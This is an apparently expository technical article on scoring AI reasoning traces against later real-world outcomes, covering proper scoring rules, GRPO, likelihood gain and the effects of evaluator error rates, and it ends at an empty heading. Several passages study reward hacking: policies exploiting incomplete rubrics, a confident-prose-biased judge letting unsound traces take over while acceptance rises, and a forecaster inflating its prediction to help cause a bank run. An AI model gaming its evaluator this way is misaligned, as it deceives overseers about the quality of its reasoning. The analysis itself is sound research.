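# Scoring AI reasoning traces against later outcomes, and the reliability of the evaluator

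## Scoring reasoning by what happened later

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method has succeeded most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer within seconds. Other questions, such as whether a government will lift a tariff or whether a share is worth buying, cannot be checked until weeks or months later. A growing body of research, mostly preprints from 2025 and 2026, uses the later outcome to score what the model wrote beforehand, in some cases including the reasoning that led to its forecast.

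In an invented example, a model is asked in January whether a regulator will approve a merger before the end of June. The model searches the news, writes several paragraphs weighing past approvals against a rival firm's objections, and gives a probability of 70%. The model, which is being trained, is called the policy, and the paragraphs are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The deadline passes without an approval, which is the realised outcome. The resolver is the process that establishes this outcome, and it may be a person, a database or another language model with access to the July news. The evaluator is the system outside the policy that turns the trace into a score. If the evaluator is a language model that reads and rates the trace, it is called a judge, and its written list of criteria is a rubric.

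*FutureWorld* (2026) runs this sequence on live questions. The system stores the question, the time of the forecast, the searches and the probability, tries to fetch the outcome on a scheduled date, and then fills in the missing reward. Waiting for outcomes is slow, so other researchers use questions about past events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the United States will suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The policy receives only articles dated up to 15 January 2026, and the resolver takes the outcome from later ones. The set-up follows *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which the resolver is separate from the policy, never receives the forecast and does not rate the trace.

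Resolvers can get the facts wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a language model with web access that summarised the news on whether an Israel–Iran ceasefire would break by 11 July 2025. According to the summary, the prediction market on the question would have resolved to Yes, but the market was trading at 0.6%. The model was supplying background for a forecast, not resolving the question, but a resolver built on a similar model could misread the same reports.

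### Right, wrong, and two better scores

The simplest scoring method counts any probability of 50% or more as a Yes and compares it with the outcome. The merger forecast fails under this method. A second trace forecasts whether a company will launch a product by June. It cites one rumour, leaves out the company's record of delays and ends at 95%. The product ships in May, so the forecast passes. Training on these scores would reinforce the careless reasoning in the second trace and discourage the careful reasoning in the first. It would also treat 51% and 95% as the same answer.

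Researchers therefore score the probability itself. If p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is (p − y)². Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
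|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, 70%, careful trace | did not happen | 0.70² = 0.49 | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
| Product, 95%, careless trace | happened | 0.05² = 0.0025 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 |

The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If the product had not shipped, the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Its logarithmic score would have been −3.00, and that score falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. Partly for this reason, Turtel and colleagues keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so the logarithmic score cannot fall below about −6.9.

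Scoring the probability keeps information that a right-or-wrong mark discards. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained two models that each picked the correct side on 77% of 126 questions, yet one had a Brier score of 0.147 and the other 0.160. Scoring the probability doesn't help the merger trace, however, which still comes out far behind. Both scoring rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, but a worse forecast can still score better on a single question. Levy gives the example of a fair die, where the correct probability of a six, 1/6, never earns the best score. If a six comes up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.69, while a reckless forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. If any other number comes up, a forecast of 0% gets the perfect score.

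Chai and colleagues looked for the same gap between reasoning and result in practice. They checked by hand for errors in 150 forecasting runs on 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Runs with errors picked the right side about as often as runs without. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors of process, but 30 questions are too few to support that claim, because a sample that small could easily miss a modest advantage for runs without errors. The result is still useful as a sign that a single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning in a single trace.

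### From scores to an update

An outcome reward is a training reward computed only from the final answer and the actual outcome, such as the negative Brier score. A process reward scores the reasoning itself, either as a whole or stage by stage. Both can be used with the same training method, which in this field is often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

GRPO starts by having the policy write several responses to one question: 8 in the experiments of Turtel and colleagues, 16 or 32 in Levy's. Each response receives a reward. The method then subtracts the average reward of the group from each one, and in the standard version divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

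advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Turtel and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division because dividing makes the strength of the update depend on how widely the sampled forecasts spread.

Suppose the policy answers the merger question four times. The table gives each answer's reward (the negative Brier score) and its advantage without division, both if no approval comes in July and if one does.

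| Forecast | Reward, no approval | Advantage | Reward, approval | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.160 | +0.318 | −0.360 | −0.207 |
| 60% | −0.360 | +0.118 | −0.160 | −0.007 |
| 70% | −0.490 | −0.012 | −0.090 | +0.063 |
| 95% | −0.903 | −0.424 | −0.003 | +0.151 |

The four texts are identical in both cases, but one decision by a regulator reverses which of them the update strengthens. Such reversals partly cancel over thousands of questions. Adding questions does not fix a second weakness: the reward arrives only once, at the end, so a sound paragraph and a foolish one in the same trace are strengthened or weakened equally. Two responses that both end at 70% also get the same advantage, even if one of them rests on an invented source. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) makes a similar point about whole models: two models can give similar probabilities and earn similar scores while reasoning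 in very different ways. A process reward can separate such cases. For instance, Chai and colleagues split each forecasting run into segments and score each segment with a rubric.

### Validity, faithfulness and usefulness

A process reward needs a standard for judging traces, and a trace can be good in more than one sense. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with each other and the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Their test for faithfulness is to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

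Usefulness, a separate matter, is how much the trace helps to predict the outcome. For problems with a fixed answer, the nearest equivalent is what *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls utility, a step's contribution to getting that answer right.

The merger case can illustrate every mismatch. If the policy misread the deadline and the trace reports its actual reasoning from the wrong date, the trace is faithful but invalid. If the policy copied a prediction market's price and then wrote a reasonable argument from past approvals, the argument is valid but unfaithful. A trace that quotes the market price with no real argument can be highly useful for prediction. The careful trace that ended at 70% was valid, but its forecast turned out to point the wrong way.

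These gaps also occur outside forecasting. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, in which the share of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. The answer to a mathematics problem is fixed in advance, whereas a forecast can also turn out right because of chance events, so a correct forecast should be an even weaker sign of a valid trace.

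Validity is also harder to check here. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as verifying arithmetic or replaying a search, and regard a judge with a rubric as a fallback whose verdict counts for less. For a forecast, mechanical checks can cover the dates, the sums and the existence of the cited articles, but a judge has to decide whether the rival firm's objection deserved ten percentage points or thirty. Even a correct verdict would cover only that trace. Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that valid steps do not establish that the model would have revised its view if the evidence had been different.

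### Four ways for the outcome to enter the score

The most direct way needs no opinion about the reasoning at all. A fixed language model, the scorer, estimates the probability of the realised outcome twice, once from the question alone and once with the trace added. The likelihood gain is the difference of the logarithms:

gain = ln q(outcome | question, trace) − ln q(outcome | question)

If the scorer gave "no approval" 40% before reading the merger trace and 30% after it, the gain is ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, so sound work is penalised. If the rumour about the product raised the scorer's probability of a launch from 60% to 90%, the gain is +0.41. The measure targets usefulness, but it depends partly on luck because it uses a single outcome. *RLP* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary text, treating the next word fragment as the outcome and rewarding a short thought if it made that fragment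 more probable. The same network writes the thought and makes the prediction, so the scorer is not external to the policy.

In another approach, the judge rates the trace without knowing the outcome, which is then used to weight the rating. Say the judge gives the merger trace 0.9 and the product trace 0.3, and the training code multiplies each rating by one minus the Brier score. The merger trace receives 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.46 and the product trace 0.3 × 0.9975 = 0.30, so the careful merger trace now scores higher. This reversal depends entirely on the judge rating the traces accurately. *Trade-R1* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for investment decisions, combining the market's return with a check that the evidence, reasoning and decision agree. Blinding the judge guards against outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher because it turned out well. Chai and colleagues also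 blind their judge, but they leave the outcome out of the reward, so theirs is purely a process reward.

A judge can instead be given the outcome deliberately, to check whether the trace identified what mattered. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this to evaluate rather than train forecasting systems. After a question resolves, a language-model agent reconstructs the dated events that led to the outcome. The benchmark then counts how many of the five most important events the forecast had named, with dates accurate to within seven days. Systems that could search and build a causal graph chose the right answer 64.4% of the time and recovered 9.8% of those events. The low figure is partly a product of the measure, because the matching rule is deliberately strict and Chi and colleagues do not treat the reconstructions as perfect causal accounts.

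Hindsight makes it easy to blame a forecaster for missing what nobody could have known. To guard against this, the audit prompt in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) requires a model to list the factors the forecast missed and state whether the evidence for each was obtainable when the forecast was made. For example, if a regulator blocked a merger because of documents that surfaced in May, a reasoning trace from January should not lose points for omitting them.

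Finally, researchers can use past outcomes to build a rubric for new traces. They collect old forecasts whose results are known, find which features of the reasoning went with accuracy, and base the rubric on those features. A judge can then rate a new trace without waiting for its outcome. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does something close to this with written explanations from forecasting tournaments. A language model scores each explanation on sixty patterns of reasoning, and LASSO, a regression method that discards uninformative predictors, combines the scores into one number. The correlation between that number and the accuracy of single forecasts was 0.19, much higher than older text-analysis methods achieved. But it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, which is weak support for rewarding or punishing any one trace. The company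 UniPat says an automated search for rubrics is behind its forecasting model EchoZ, but the claims for it come from a press release.

### Kinds of evaluator error

A false acceptance occurs when the evaluator rewards a trace or answer that should fail, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects one that should pass. Which ones should pass depends on the standard. A high score for the product trace is a false acceptance if the standard is validity, but may be correct if the standard is usefulness. If the reward is a graded number instead of a pass or fail, both terms also require a cutoff between passing and failing scores.

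Errors differ in pattern as well as direction. Random error does not depend on the kind of trace or question, as when a judge rates the same text slightly differently each time it reads it. Systematic error varies with the kind of trace or question. For example, a judge might pass long traces more readily than short ones, or be too lenient on questions about technology companies. Turtel and colleagues make a similar distinction for forecasts between bias, which shifts probabilities in a consistent direction, and noise, which does not. Averaging over many traces reduces random error but not systematic error.

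Luck in how events turn out mostly adds random error to the scores. If the policy's 70% forecasts are well founded, about three in ten of the predicted events still won't happen, and nothing in the traces shows which. A faulty rubric adds systematic error. If the merger rubric doesn't check that cited sources exist, no trace on any question loses points for inventing one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that policies may exploit incomplete rubrics like this to raise their scores without doing better work, which is usually called reward hacking.

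## Theory: when a later outcome scores a trace fairly

A careless trace can score higher than a careful one on a single outcome. Over many questions, under certain conditions, the trace that leads to more accurate probabilities is guaranteed to earn the higher average score. This guarantee comes from the study of proper scoring rules, which began in meteorology in the 1950s. It applies directly to numerical forecasts, but a written trace must first go through a scorer that turns the text into a probability, and this step adds new ways for the guarantee to fail.

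### Why honest probabilities score best on average

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but reports p. Her expected logarithmic score is then

S(p) = b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is b/p − (1 − b)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below b, zero when p equals b and negative when p is above b, so the honest report has the highest expected score. Any other report costs her, on average,

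S(b) − S(p) = b ln(b/p) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero for the honest report and positive for any other. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report has the best expected score, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

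The logarithm is essential here. Without it, the forecaster's reward would be the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. Her expected reward would then be bp + (1 − b)(1 − p), a straight line in p, so with b = 0.7 she would do best by reporting p = 1. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards with and without the logarithm, based on the probability a model gives to a reference answer after writing its reasoning. Pushing that probability towards 1 does no harm in a mathematics problem, where the reference answer is correct, but it would train overconfidence in forecasts of a merger with a 70% chance of approval.

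Properness determines which report is best, but not how to rank the others. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If an event has a true chance of 10%, the Brier score favours a forecast of 1% over one of 20%, because 1% is slightly closer. The logarithmic score favours 20%, because it heavily penalises the 1% forecast in the one case in ten when the event happens. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most for rare events.

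Standard GRPO can also make a proper score improper, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four merger forecasts of 40%, 60%, 70% and 95%, the Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.27 if the merger is not approved and 0.13 if it is. After the division, the same difference in reward therefore counts about twice as much if the merger is approved. If the true chance of approval is 70% and these two standard deviations stay fixed, the forecast with the best average reward is about 83%. Dr. GRPO omits the division and so avoids this distortion. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem with the skill scores used in weather forecasting, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. These scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

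### Likelihood gain and its parts

With o for the outcome, x for the question and its background material (the context), z for the trace and p for the scorer's probability, the likelihood gain is

gain(z) = log p(o | x, z) − log p(o | x)

The first term is the logarithmic score of the forecast that the scorer makes after reading the trace. The second term does not depend on the trace, so subtracting it cannot change which trace has the best average. When GRPO compares several traces on one question, the second term cancels out. Subtracting it helps when comparing scores across questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores on different sets of cases mix a forecaster's skill with the predictability of the cases. Subtracting a baseline reduces that problem but does not remove it.

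Gains also add up. Split the trace into steps z₁ to z_T, and credit each step with the change it makes:

gain of step t = log p(o | x, z₁ … z_t) − log p(o | x, z₁ … z_(t−1))

When the gains of all steps are added, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is log p(o | x, z) − log p(o | x), the gain of the whole trace. Suppose three paragraphs move the scorer's probability of an event from 50% to 60%, then down to 45%, then up to 70%, and the event happens. Their gains are +0.182, −0.288 and +0.442 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which add up to +0.336, or ln(0.70/0.50).

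Because of this property, a policy cannot raise its total by cutting the same trace into more steps, and researchers can see where in the text the probability moved. But a step's credit doesn't always reflect its quality. If two paragraphs report the same fact, the first receives nearly all the credit. The second paragraph in the example may have been the soundest of the three, since a fair account of the opposing evidence lowers an event's probability even if the event later happens.

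### What the gain measures on average

*RLP* contains the identity that connects likelihood gain to accuracy. Fix the context and the trace, and let the outcome follow its true distribution p*. The expected gain is then

CE(p*, scorer without trace) − CE(p*, scorer with trace)

Here CE(p*, p) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(o) when outcomes follow p*. It is lowest when p matches p*. The result holds because the average difference between two logarithms is the difference between their averages. A trace therefore has a positive expected gain exactly when it brings the scorer's probabilities closer to the true ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

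In one example, an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a scorer starts with an estimate of 0.5. Trace A moves the estimate to 0.7, and trace B moves it to 0.95.

| Trace | Scorer's probability | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.34 | −0.51 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.95 | +0.64 | −2.30 | −0.24 |

Trace B scores higher than trace A seven times in ten, but it loses so much in the other three cases that its average is negative. No trace on this question can have a higher average than A. A lowers the scorer's cross-entropy from 0.69 nats to 0.61, the lowest possible value.

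A's advantage becomes clear only over many questions. A's gain minus B's is −0.31 with probability 0.7 and +1.79 with probability 0.3, so the difference has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.96. Over n independent questions of the same kind, the standard error of the mean is 0.96/√n, so the mean difference exceeds two standard errors once n passes about 35. B still has the higher total about 15% of the time after ten questions and about 3% of the time after 35.

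B is also an easy case, because 0.95 is a large error. If B had moved the scorer to 0.80, the same test would need about 310 questions, and halving the error again would roughly quadruple that number. Training can work without such certainty about any pair of traces, since it pools small updates over thousands of questions. But a researcher who wants to show that one style of reasoning beats another needs enough questions to detect the difference.

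### What RLP trained

RLP used likelihood gain to reward thoughts that help a network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. A slowly updated copy of the same network provides the baseline by predicting the token without the thought. RLP uses a lagged copy because the improving model would move too far from a frozen one, while a copy with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero.

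RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary further training on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9%. After identical later training, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the other model 39.9%. In a separate comparison with equal compute, RLP led by 5.3 points even though ordinary training used 35 times as much data. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP, but its score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.6% to 57.2% at that stage.

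These benchmarks grade final answers, so they are evidence that the thoughts were useful, not that they were valid. The setting also differs from forecasting in two ways that matter for theory. First, the next token is already in the training text, so outcomes are plentiful and available immediately, whereas a distant event gives one outcome after months. Second, the policy scores its own thoughts. An outside scorer may extract much less from the same text, or may have information the policy lacks.

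### Scorers that know too little or too much

A trace gets credit only for what the scorer can use. Suppose trace A contains a sound legal argument for 70%, but the scorer cannot follow it and moves only from 50% to 52%. The average gain drops from 0.08 to 0.015. A trace that says "the chance is 70%" with no argument might move the same scorer to 70% and score the full 0.08. Training on such scores would favour unsupported assertions over reasoning.

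Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a result that may be related, though in their experiments the policy did its own scoring. Rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer shortened the traces at first in every setting. The traces later recovered their length on mathematics problems with checkable answers but stayed very short on tasks with long written answers. On those tasks, the models did about as well as models fine-tuned directly on the answers without any reasoning. A reward for length and a penalty for drifting from the original model each preserved the reasoning but hurt performance.

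The opposite problem arises when the scorer's training data already include the outcome. Suppose the scorer assigns 98% to the actual outcome before reading any trace, and reading trace A, which contains good reasons for uncertainty, lowers that to 90%. Trace A then scores ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085 whether the event happened or not, while an empty trace would score zero. Adding more questions doesn't remove this penalty, because it is the same on every question, and the policy learns to write traces that don't change the scorer's prediction. The remedy is to use a scorer whose training data end before the outcome became known.

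Leaked knowledge in the policy violates another assumption behind the identity, that the trace is fixed before the outcome is drawn. A policy trained on news of the outcome can produce a trace that supports whichever outcome occurred. In the example above, its average gain could approach 0.69 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.08 for a trace based on the question alone.

### Outcomes that move together

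The figure of 35 questions applies when their outcomes are independent. Sixteen traces on one question provide only one observation of how events turned out. Different questions can also depend on the same cause. For example, one court ruling may decide a hundred questions about tariffs on different goods.

If every pair of score differences has correlation ρ, then n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.02, about 115 questions are equivalent to 35 independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about nine, and no number of questions is equivalent to more than ten, so the test between A and B never reaches two standard errors. More questions about the same events then add almost no information, and researchers need questions from unrelated fields or other periods. Waghmare and Ziegel list several statistical tests for differences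 between forecasters' average scores.

### Forecasts that change what happens

The derivation of properness also assumed that the report p has no effect on the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. It fails when people act on forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for forecasts that can change the reality they describe, making the forecasts come true or turn out wrong.

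Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In the example's formula, a forecast of p leads to a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Only three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, equal the chance of a run that results from making them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the honest answers for that reason. Under the logarithmic score, however, a forecast of 97% does better. It raises the chance of a run to about 94% and scores −0.25 on average, compared with −0.33 for a forecast of 10% or 90% and −0.67 for one of 60%. The forecaster gets a better score by overstating the danger and helping to cause the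 run, because a nearly certain event is easier to score well on.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth strictly proper scoring rule is used. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no events whose dependence on the forecast is limited, they can design scoring rules that make the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

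Boeken and colleagues examine a different remedy, the conditional forecast. A forecast of rising Covid-19 infections may lead a government to impose distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be correct if the forecasts affect infections only through distancing. Ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general, because the forecasts influence which policy the government chooses, and only the forecast for that policy is scored. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct forecasts are the best strategy in some decision problems, or with a different score that estimates the gap between the forecast and the distribution it produces.

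In training, the size of this problem depends on when the policy writes its trace. If the question is about a past event, the forecast cannot alter the outcome, so the usual derivation holds. Live forecasts that stay private until the deadline are almost as safe. The risk grows when investors or officials act on forecasts from a system that is still being trained on the outcomes.

### Traces that did not guide the answer

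The gain formula includes the outcome, the context and the trace, but not the policy's own answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because the policy need not produce an answer during training. It is a drawback for a researcher who wants better decisions, because a policy could write a trace that moves the scorer's probability to 70%, then bet as if the chance were 95%, and the trace would still earn its full reward. Adding an outcome reward for the policy's own forecast penalises the bad bet, but researchers still have to alter the trace's steps to test whether it is faithful.

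### Hindsight credit assignment

Older work in reinforcement learning uses later outcomes in a way that looks almost identical. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from an outcome and ask how relevant an earlier action was to reaching it. They compare h(a | x, o), the probability that the agent took action a in situation x given that outcome o followed, with π(a | x), the probability that it would take that action anyway. By Bayes' rule,

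h(a | x, o) / π(a | x) = P(o | x, a) / P(o | x)

The logarithm of the right-hand side has the same form as the likelihood gain, with the action in place of the trace. But here the ratio multiplies later rewards, and an action with a ratio of 1 receives no credit for them.

Hindsight credit assignment also uses the actual probabilities of what happens after an action, while likelihood gain uses the scorer's beliefs. A private forecast does not affect the merger, so if the trace draws only on information in x, the true ratio is 1 for every trace, good or bad. Likelihood gain can still differ from zero because the trace can change what the scorer believes.

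Harutyunyan and colleagues also offer a version that conditions on the total reward instead of the event, but this does not help with a single forecast either. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 70% and 95% never earn the same reward, so you can tell from the reward which of them the policy made. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, note that when the action is certain in hindsight, the update reduces to REINFORCE, the basic method that strengthens whatever the policy did in proportion to its reward.

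Hindsight helps more when an early action matters and many irrelevant events follow. Ramesh and colleagues test this with a 50-step task in which only the first action counts and random rewards arrive at every step before the last. Given a perfect hindsight model, their method learned the right first action much faster than an earlier method that applied hindsight only to future rewards. In a simpler two-action problem, their method cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. Real hindsight models are imperfect and go out of date as the policy changes, which they regard as a key challenge. They also find that standard methods are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

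*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. After a run ends, a frozen copy of the policy computes the probability of each action twice, once in its original context and once with the final result added. The method adjusts the ratio of the two for the length of the action and the average over the run, and uses it to weight the final reward. It then compares actions taken from the same situation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.4% success on simulated household tasks and 79.4% on a shopping task, 5.5 and 5.6 points above GiGPO, a related method without hindsight. The baseline figures come from other publications, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

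Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that their weights express relevance in retrospect, not causal contribution. That distinction would matter even more for written reasoning. A model told that the merger failed will probably treat a paragraph about the rival firm's objections as more natural, and one about past approvals as less natural, regardless of how much weight each deserved in January.

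## Theory: how an evaluator's errors change the policy

Unlike luck in how events turn out, an evaluator's mistakes may not average out over many independent questions, because the same evaluator reads every trace. The effect of these mistakes is easiest to work out for an evaluator that either passes or fails each response. Most of the theory comes from work on mathematics and programming, where researchers call such an evaluator a verifier and use it to check final answers.

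### Constant error rates

Let a be the false acceptance rate among traces that should fail, and b the false rejection rate among traces that should pass. If a share s of the policy's traces should pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail 0, then

expected reward = (1 − b)s + a(1 − s) = a + (1 − a − b)s

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7s. Raising the true pass rate s from 50% to 60% raises the reward by 7 points instead of 10. The constant 0.1 has no effect on training, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The factor 1 − a − b determines the signal's strength. At a = b = 0.4, the signal has a fifth of its full strength but still favors good traces. It vanishes when a + b equals 1 and reverses above 1, so the policy gets a higher reward by writing fewer good traces.

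A weaker signal mostly slows training, but it can also change the final policy. Many set-ups subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 without changing the penalty is equivalent to making the penalty 43% larger, so the final policy stays closer to the starting model.

The formula also covers training that ignores the text of the trace. Suppose a trace should pass if its reasoning is valid, but training passes any trace whose forecast lands on the right side of 50%. If 70% of valid traces and 60% of invalid ones pass, then b = 0.3, a = 0.6 and the signal about validity has a tenth of its full strength. In the forecasting runs that Chai and colleagues checked by hand, the two percentages were about the same, which would put the signal's strength near zero.

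### Two corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to compensate for known error rates. The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward. If r is the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass receives a reward of 1.29 and a fail receives −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its reward averages 1, while a wrong answer's averages 0. However, the rewards become more variable. In the forecasting example, where the factor is 0.1, a pass would receive +4 and a fail −6, a range of ten points for a reward meant to run from 0 to 1.

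The forward correction avoids the division. It weights the update for a response by b after a pass and by b − 1 after a fail, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the first example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore applies no net weight to correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the share of correct ones. This method requires an estimate of only b.

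Both corrections assume that a + b is below 1, that a and b are the same for every problem and response, and that the errors are otherwise unrelated to what the policy samples. Under those assumptions, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, because the expected reward increases linearly with s. The forward weights are the verdict minus the constant 1 − b, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. So in theory the corrections affect only the size and variability of the updates.

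In standard GRPO, the backward correction would not change even those, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues point this out and pass their corrected values directly to the update. Their corrected and uncorrected runs therefore also differ in reward normalisation, which may account for part of the gains they measured.

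Those gains were modest with a real verifier. Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers in unexpected formats. A small language model rechecked some of the rejected answers to estimate b. The forward correction raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Overturning the mistaken rejections without correcting the update did worse than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models.

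The corrections made a much larger difference when Cai and colleagues broke the assumption that error rates are constant. They set false acceptance at 20% throughout, but false rejection at 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in awkward formats. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the four models, from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The formula does not explain the drop, because correct answers in awkward formats still passed more often (55%) than wrong answers (20%). Details of the training method, such as the normalisation, are a more likely cause than a reversed signal.

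### When some unsound traces please the evaluator

The signal does reverse if the evaluator accepts a particular kind of bad trace more often than it accepts sound ones. Suppose a judge is biased toward confident prose, and accepts 90% of the unsound traces a policy writes in that style but 80% of the sound ones (valid, as defined earlier). Unsound traces start at 10% of samples.

A simple model of training is the exponential-weights update, which multiplies the share of each kind of trace by exp(step size × average reward) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With a step size of 1 and average rewards of 0.9 for unsound traces and 0.8 for sound ones, each update multiplies the odds of an unsound trace by exp(0.9 − 0.8), or about 1.105. Raising those odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, takes about 44 updates (ln 81 / 0.1).

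| Updates | Unsound traces | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81% |
| 10 | 23% | 82% |
| 22 | 50% | 85% |
| 44 | 90% | 89% |

Anyone watching only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement. The number of updates depends on the step size, and at a step size of 0.1 the same change would take about 440 updates instead of 44. It depends much less on how rare the unsound traces are at first. If they start at 1% instead of 10%, they reach 90% after about 68 updates.

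A penalty for leaving the starting model limits how far the policy shifts towards unsound traces. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus 0.05 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model. If unsound traces start at 10% and the judge favours them by 0.1, the best policy multiplies their starting odds by exp(0.1/0.05) = 7.4. The odds become 0.82, and unsound traces settle near 45%. Doubling the penalty weight would hold them to 23%, and halving it would let them reach 86%. The penalty also limits good changes. If the judge had favoured sound traces by the same margin, and those had started at 10%, they would also have stopped at 45%.

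With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this judge is in the reversed range, but a test before training might not reveal it if most of the policy's early unsound traces are clumsy and the judge rejects them. Suppose half of all traces are clumsy and unsound and pass 10% of the time, 45% are sound, and 5% are unsound but confident. The false acceptance rate over all unsound traces is then only 17%, and a + b is 0.37.

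Training with the same update and a fixed judge improves the policy at first. After five updates, clumsy traces have fallen to 3% of the total and sound ones have risen to 82%. Most of the remaining unsound traces are then confident ones, so the false acceptance rate is 78%. By the sixth update, a + b exceeds 1 and the share of sound traces starts to fall. After 44 updates, it is 10%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a similar result for a real verifier, which correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The rates a and b therefore depend on both the evaluator and the policy it grades, and researchers need to measure them again as training proceeds.

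### Rising reward and falling correctness

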